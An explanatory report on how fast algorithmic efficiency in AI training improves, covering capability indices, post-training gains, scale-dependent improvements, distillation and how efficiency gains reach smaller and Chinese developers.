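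C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that keeps every score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. With a slope of 3, a model scores 82% if its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 18% if it is half a unit below.

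A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The team had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model shares a test with each of them. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to 0. They also set its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

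The public ECI uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

Nothing in the index itself involves compute or dates. To get a rate of efficiency gains, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

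C_m = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the return to more compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's open models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four sizes in each. Models in one family share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability.

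With k known, subtracting k × ln F from a model's capability leaves b. Among frontier models that developers had not distilled from others, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year

A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in total. Training compute has grown about 5x a year, which accounts for 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, of that rise. The remaining 0.28 corresponds to an efficiency gain of 5.3x a year.

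Because k is an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families imply gains of 5x and 4x a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x, and the team could not explain why. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. The calculation also assumes that improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the team says it lacks the data to test.

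*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way degrees Celsius do. Doubling every number in the index would not change the estimated rate, which depends only on the ratio of two changes in capability, but units that vary in size along the scale would distort it. The team estimated k from LLaMA models, the newest released in 2024, and applies it to much stronger models. If gaining a unit near the top of the scale takes less extra compute than gaining one lower down, the 6x estimate is too high.

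The index also suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, the yearly rise went from 0.35 to 0.69 around that time. If k and the growth of compute had stayed the same, the efficiency gain would have had to rise from about 1.6x to 12x a year.

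That jump is probably larger than the real change in training efficiency. Reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute to answer each question, which does not count as training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a faster trend on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

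### Putting post-training in units of compute

Post-training improvements are hard to compare because one can raise a model's score a great deal on one benchmark and leave it unchanged on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. This is a compute multiplier for techniques that come after pretraining or change only how people use the model. The researchers ran no experiments and instead compared pairs of models using published results. For instance, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken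 more than 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 20x. Most of the estimates are lower bounds like this one, because the larger model did worse and would have needed still more compute to match the smaller one.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
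| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26x on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Further training on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5x in science, over 67x in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x in following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

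The InstructGPT figures show how much these gains depend on the task. The 3,900-fold gain applies to following instructions, not to efficiency in general. Pretraining alone isn't designed to teach a model to follow instructions, so even an enormous amount more of it is a poor substitute for a little training on that task. The gains were also measured at the model sizes in the original papers and may not hold at other sizes. Multiplying them together would ignore any overlap between them.

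This method measures the size of individual steps. Calculating a yearly rate would also require knowing how often such steps occur and how well they combine. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the method to the most important recent step, estimating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gain from early reasoning models was around 10x on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Pretraining would have taken a little over two years to improve that much at the rate from the 2024 regression. Ho's list of estimates includes only one yearly figure for post-training, an informal 3x from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

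### The yearly rates compared

Amodei guessed about 4x a year, the rate used to judge DeepSeek-V3, because he believed progress had probably sped up a lot since the 2020 paper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It estimated algorithmic gains of about 3x a year by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware.

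| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time | What is held fixed | Better data counted | Post-training counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet target, 2012–2019 | 1.68x | 16 months | Accuracy on photographs | No | No |
| Regression on language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 8.4 months | Perplexity | Yes | No |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | About 4x | 6 months | Performance, apparently per dollar | Not stated | Not stated |
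| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | About 3x | 7.6 months | Benchmark score, by cost of running | Yes | Yes |
| Stitched benchmarks, 2025 | About 6x | 4.6 months | Capability index | Yes | Partly |
| Catch-up lines, 2025 | About 60x | 2 months | Benchmark index | Yes | Partly |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | About 10x | 3.6 months | General capability | Yes | Yes |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months for the regression, 6 months for Amodei's guess and 7½ months for the estimate from prices. These estimates describe different things, so their similarity doesn't independently confirm one number. The regression is about the compute for pretraining, the estimate from prices is about the cost of running finished models, and Amodei goes on to use 4x as the yearly fall in training costs. If that 4x includes cheaper chips, the part due to better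 methods is smaller. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x per year since 2023. Dividing 4 by 1.49 gives 2.7, the same rate as the regression, but the inputs are so rough that the exact match is luck.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2–6x a year from a 2024 study. That range is essentially the confidence interval of the regression, so it should not count as separate evidence.

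Much of the difference between the early and late estimates comes from what they include. Hernandez and Brown trained every design on the same photographs, so better data could not contribute. The regression included gains from data but covered only pretraining. Ho's 10x estimate is meant to cover everything, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Ho, who was also first author of the regression and the benchmark study, calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

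Ho also doubts that new algorithms could account for a rate of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are not very different. Ho thinks that better data explains a good part of the gap, and that some older inventions save more compute as models grow. Distillation can also inflate estimates of efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Developers may also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is in everyday use.

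These differences compound quickly. Over three years, a gain of 2.7x a year cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 20, 6x a year by 216, and 10x a year by 1,000. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year, but choosing between 3x and 10x is still largely a matter of judgement.

### Separating better methods from more compute

The newest models usually have both the most compute and the best methods, so data on released models can't cleanly show which of the two made them better. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A simplified version of the 2024 regression shows how it arises. Leave out the parameter term and the irreducible loss, and the equation becomes

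ln L = ln B − b × ln D − b × g × (Y − Y0)

where b is the return to more data and g the yearly growth in efficiency. Now suppose every developer increases its training data at the same yearly rate s. The loss then falls along a line with slope b × (s + g), and the data reveal only that product. Say the slope is 0.10 and s is 1, so that datasets grow 2.7x a year. A b of 0.05 with a g of 1 fits perfectly, and so does a b of 0.08 with a g of 0.25. The first pair means that efficiency improves 2.7x a year, and the second means 1.3x. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

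The regression can produce an estimate because developers in the same year train on different amounts of data. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this estimate can still be wrong, because the regression assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year. Some are ahead of others, and each decides how much to scale after testing its methods in small experiments.

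The direction of the error depends on whether companies with better methods use more data or less. If they use more, the regression attributes to scale some of the gains that came from better methods, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they use less because they can stay ahead without it, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between quality of methods and dataset size lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and −0.5 raised it to 93%.

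Whitfill suspects the estimate is too high because controlled experiments give a very different value for b. When researchers vary the amount of data and keep the methods fixed, b comes out around 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. The estimated growth in efficiency is the time trend divided by b, so a value of b nine times too small would make that growth nine times too fast. Applying the full correction to the 2.7x figure would leave only about 1.12x a year. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and the two values of b could differ for other reasons. The 2024 paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset, but Ho has since accepted that the criticism could be devastating. According to Ho's list, a separate 2025 analysis by Whitfill and two colleagues still found about 3x a year, with an interval from 2x to 40x.

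The benchmark study partly avoids the problem by estimating the return to compute within model families that share a recipe, but its result depends on twelve models from one company. All the studies of released models also rely on outside estimates of training compute, which companies rarely disclose. Kaplan says such estimates have typically been too high for Anthropic's models. Overestimating the compute of recent models makes efficiency gains look smaller than they are, so this error would bias the results in the opposite direction from the one Whitfill suspects.

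Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments that change compute or methods separately. Gundlach and colleagues did this with older and newer designs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* added known improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and measured how much compute each one saved at equal loss. Public contests to train a GPT-2-class model as fast as possible provide similar evidence. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that nearly all the time saved in one such contest between 2024 and 2026 came from needing fewer FLOP. Faster code contributed a factor of only about 1.1, although the starting code was already highly optimised. These experiments can show what caused a gain, but their models are tiny by commercial standards. The small GPT-2 had about 165 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 activates more than 200 times as many for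 a single token.

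## Why the size of a gain depends on the scale of training

A multiplier measured on a model with 165 million parameters holds for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 only if the improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The 2024 regression and the stitched benchmarks both rely on this assumption. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that it is wrong for some of the most important improvements.

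### Parallel and diverging curves

Take only the reducible part of the loss. Suppose it falls as A × C^(−a) with an old method and as B × C^(−b) with a new one. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, a new method with multiplier M reaches it with C/M, so

A × C^(−a) = B × (C/M)^(−b)

Solving for M gives

M = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so M is constant. The two curves are then parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. When b is larger than a, the new line is steeper and M grows as a power of C.

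For example, if a = 0.06 and b = 0.08, the exponent is 0.25, so M grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. The table compares an improvement of this kind, worth 2x at 10^18 FLOP, with one worth 5x at every scale.

| Compute the old method needs | Constant improvement | Steeper improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 5x | 0.63x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 5x | 2x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 5x | 6.3x |
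| 10^22 FLOP | 5x | 20x |

A lab that tested both improvements at 10^18 FLOP and could adopt only one would choose the constant one, and at 10^22 FLOP it would give up a factor of four in compute efficiency. At 10^16 FLOP, the steeper improvement needs about 1.6 times as much compute as the old method.

### Old designs retrained at several sizes

The gains in the 2024 regression compound to about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced these gains. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one modern component at a time for an older one and retuning the learning rate. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

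The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal signals at a stable size, to an earlier point in each layer. AdamW gave a 1.67x gain over plain gradient descent. The rotating position encoding that *LeRoPE* later refined gave 1.44x over the original encoding, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%. Even multiplied together, with no reduction for overlap, these gains are far below 22,000x.

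The team then trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to their early forms, and an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. The modern and retro transformers gave nearly parallel lines, so about four years of refinements had shifted the curve with little change in its slope. The LSTM's line was flatter, with an exponent of 0.067 against the transformer's 0.093. At a reducible loss of 3.4 the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times. With these exponents, M grows as C^0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

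The team identified one other gain that grows with scale, the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the earlier scaling law, from 2020, on small models. Following it wasted little compute at the sizes they had tested, but more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the two scaling laws instead of measuring it. They had to assume that developers followed the 2020 law until Chinchilla replaced it, and for many models it is unclear whether they did.

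Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that the trend in notable models reached in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by the 2020 law | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing to Chinchilla | 3.7x | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | 3,360x | 100% |

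The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360. At small scales, the team estimates that the total gain is less than 100x, including an allowance for inventions it did not test. Over the eleven years from 2012, that averages at most about 1.5x a year, compared with 2.1x at the 2023 scale.

Because of this dependence on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can partly reflect growth in compute rather than new algorithms. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1x a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a world that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then only builds larger ones. If the transformer's advantage were ten times greater at 2025 scales than at 2018 scales, the regression would record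 an extra 10x of algorithmic progress over those seven years, even though the algorithm had not changed.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Measured against LSTMs, the series becomes 63% more efficient each year, but its advantage over dense transformers of the same period stays at 2x, a growth rate of zero.

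### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352x figure extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude, and nobody is likely to train an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP to check it. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The estimates have also changed considerably. The first version of the paper put the 2023 total at 6,930x, as did the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The November 2026 revision cut the total to 3,360x, and the team's sensitivity checks gave values from 485x to 35,860x. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes barely changed, from 89% in the first version to 88% in the revision. The evidence that these two changes account for most of the gain is therefore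 stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the paper tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, and lists many from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A reply defending the paper points out that most of these came after mid-2023, while the study set out to explain an estimate for 2012 to 2023. That answers the objection to the decomposition but doesn't explain the years since. The study also omits better data and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) from its total because the published estimates for them are very uncertain.

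It doesn't cover post-training either. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 reply, the research organisation Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable problems depends strongly on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models level off sooner. Forethought admits that no one has measured a curve for this, and it is hard to see how to measure one cleanly, since the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

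### Gains that grow, shrink or reverse

Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2x, taken from earlier literature, because these models are hard to train at very small sizes. Forethought thinks this understates the role of scale. It cites *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which fitted a scaling law where the advantage over dense models grows with compute. The law predicts a gain above 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its parameters. Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the 2023 total from 3,360x to nearly 12,000x, if the gains didn't overlap.

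Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* notes that a sparse model needs more tokens per active parameter than a dense one, so training both at the dense model's ratio hides some of the gain. The commenter reads published experiments as showing that, with the right ratio for each model, the gain is 3x when one parameter in eight is active and 6x when one in 32 is. Theory offers some support for the view that the gain stays constant as training scales. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense networks, counted in active parameters, and describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants. The fitted law accurately predicted test points outside the range it was fitted on, which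 is better evidence for models people actually train, but its figure for 10^22 FLOP is still a prediction.

Gains from better optimisers, by contrast, may shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Matrix-based optimisers such as Muon were up to 1.4 times faster than AdamW at the smallest size but only about 1.1 times faster at the largest. Many published claims of a 2x speedup came from comparisons with a weak baseline. Raising only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe doubled its speed on a 100-million-parameter model.

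*Muon* reports the opposite trend. It found a saving of about half, which grew slightly with size. Its experiments reused AdamW's settings for Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and found that even similar optimisers can need very different settings. Their result therefore deserves more weight, and *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) notes that others have also seen the saving in data shrink as models grow. Still, 1.2 billion parameters is small, and a fall from 1.4x to 1.1x over one order of magnitude doesn't show where the decline would stop. The best optimiser also depended on the ratio of text to parameters. Muon did best at ordinary ratios, but two other matrix-based optimisers overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio.

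A gain at small scale can become a loss at larger scale. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. With little compute, the unfiltered text produced the worst models. But at 330 million parameters or more, it produced better models than all five filtered versions after enough passes through the data. Filtering leaves less text to learn from, and each repetition of that text helps less, while larger models seem able to learn what is useful from bad pages. The 330-million-parameter model even improved when the researchers added documents with their words in random order.

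This result gives today's developers no reason to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole of a 240-trillion-token crawl would start to beat using one standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP, some 300,000 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. But the result shows that the better of two methods in a small experiment can be the worse one in a large enough run.

Some gains change with scale, so a lab can't measure their value with one small experiment. It has to train models of several sizes and check whether the gap between the curves is widening or closing. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas that look good only at large scale are harder to catch, because a lab may drop them before reaching that scale. But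 they become easier to spot as scale grows. Forethought remarks that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM so clearly that no one could overlook it.

### What smaller developers gain

An average rate of progress, estimated from models that were growing, can overstate what a smaller developer gets from published advances. The closest thing to an independent measurement at a fixed scale comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). The study combined published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations on up to 10^19 FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the rate estimated for the field in the regression.

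Over the six years, newer recipes gave a 3.7x gain and newer text a 12.0x gain. The modest gain from recipes is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements since the first transformers have added little at small scale. The experiment can't test whether those refinements matter more in large runs. Patel and Han suspect that some do, because many of them serve to keep very large runs stable. They also think that selecting text carefully matters most for small models, which have less capacity to waste on low-quality text. If they are right on both points, a smaller developer could gain less than the leaders from new architectures and more from better public data.

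The transformer is now available to everyone, so its steeper curve no longer gives one developer an advantage over another, but a successor's could. If a new design steepened the curve as much as the transformer did, the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that the leaders would get a multiplier about 3.6 times as large as a developer training with a hundredth of their compute would get from the same published paper.

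## How efficiency gains reach smaller developers

When a developer publishes a better training method, a competitor with a hundredth of its compute can use the method to build models it previously lacked the compute to train. The larger developer can use the same method to build even better models. Pilz, Heim and Brown built a simple model of these two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

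### The access effect and the performance effect

The model relates performance p to the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f(i)

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also give every developer a better model for the same money, which is called the performance effect.

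Suppose a smaller developer trains with 10^24 FLOP and a leading developer with 10^26. Budgets and chip prices stay fixed, and both developers gain 4x a year in algorithmic efficiency.

| Year | Smaller developer's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 100 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 100 |
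| 3.3 | 10^26 | 10^28 | 100 |

The smaller developer reaches the leader's starting point after

t = log(100) / log(4) ≈ 3.3 years

and is then as far behind as ever, because the leader has also moved on by a factor of 100. The wait depends heavily on the yearly gain. It would be 4.6 years at the 2.7x of the 2024 regression and two years at Ho's guess of 10x. At the 1.57x that Patel and Han measured in small training runs, it would be about ten years.

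A developer with a fixed multiple of a smaller developer's compute keeps a constant lead in performance only while more compute still helps. On Amodei's illustrative curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points, a hundredfold advantage gives a 40-point lead until the leader nears 100%. After that, the smaller developer catches up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer gives a noticeable advantage.

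Budgets also change. If both developers also increase their training compute 5x a year, roughly the recent growth rate at the frontier, their effective compute grows 20x a year and the smaller one stays about a year and a half behind. If only the leader's compute grows at that rate, the delay lengthens from a year and a half to 3.3 years by the time the smaller developer reaches the leader's starting point.

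### Whether everyone gets the same gains

Pilz and colleagues doubt that all developers benefit equally from efficiency gains, though they assume it for simplicity. Frontier developers publish less than they used to, and some design their own chips. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought these companies' algorithmic advances were spreading mainly through employees who changed jobs. Some improvements also save proportionally more compute in larger runs, as the transformer did.

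*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) examines how efficiency gains reach Chinese and open-weight developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. An improvement that helps larger and smaller developers equally leaves that ratio unchanged, so Ho looked for gains that help smaller developers more.

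Published papers are the easiest route to trace. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek invented only five of the 17 listed for its own model, and that share is probably too high, since companies tend to cite their own work. Open-weight developers also publish a good deal themselves, which is how Yandex came to adopt Moonshot's attention residuals. But the largest companies read the same papers, so publication helps them too.

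A developer can also reconstruct a method that its inventor has kept private. In 2021 a small academic team took less than seven months to build RoseTTAFold, an imitation of DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2. The team knew the outline of the architecture but not the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's estimate used about half as much training compute. Similarly, several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Once a company knows that an idea works, it can justify putting far more effort into it.

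Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works. Researchers move in both directions, and the richer companies can pay more. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

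Smaller developers can make their own discoveries, and the compute required has often been modest. For each of 36 improvements, Barnett added up the training compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments for the transformer ran on one machine with eight chips and took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of the improvements took almost no FLOP because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, though testing them can require many chips. Developers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could still have produced about half of the improvements.

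These totals leave out failed ideas and most of the later work to check that an improvement holds at scale. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the FLOP used also grew about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would equal the whole training budget of the smaller developer in the example above.

Ho draws a less encouraging lesson from the same history. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and both had plenty of compute, regardless of the minimum these advances required. The two findings are compatible if a successful experiment takes little compute but finding it takes many attempts. A smaller developer can then contribute important inventions, as DeepSeek has, without inventing faster than the leaders overall.

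### Distillation

Distillation lets a smaller developer benefit from a leading developer's training without knowing how it was done. In the strict sense, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Companies now use the word more loosely for training on the teacher's written answers, which any paying customer can collect.

Training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs takes little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. One pass over those tokens takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter student, by the 6 × N × D rule. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took over 4,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out the student's pretraining, but Alibaba had already done that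 and released the model.

Epoch AI lists the scores of R1 and four models distilled from it on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
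| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion total parameters, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size. The smallest student keeps most of R1's MATH score but is not far above guessing on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test. A developer who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation saves orders of magnitude of compute, but the saving on GPQA is several-fold.

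Ho tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by several times, but less than tenfold. The evidence for this is thin. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, even though the mini model is probably several times smaller. However, OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

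Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. It needs a stronger teacher model, and a frontier developer can withhold its best model or offer it only to selected customers. A developer using distillation also needs to do its own reinforcement learning to build reasoning that works across many kinds of task. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Qwen model on answers from o1 in 2024, warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

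### The accusations of September 2026

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and greatly reduces their development time and costs.

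The advisory is more convincing that the practice exists than about how it affected particular models. It calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of distilled data. It then lists the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 and R1 in mind, but data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't explain the low cost of the original V3.

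China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the advisory appeared, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry mostly defended distillation, and much of the disagreement is about whether the companies did anything wrong.

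Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) is a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. These describe researchers collecting answers from American models and companies building software to automate the process. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to developers short of chips because an American model answers a hard question once, and the Chinese team can reuse the answer in training. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

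The second view fits the technical record better. Training on distilled answers doesn't make a chip multiply faster or reduce the number of parameters used for each token, and DeepSeek's savings in both areas are well documented. But distillation could account for much of the improvement in reasoning and coding after pretraining. To measure its share, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

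### How far behind smaller developers are

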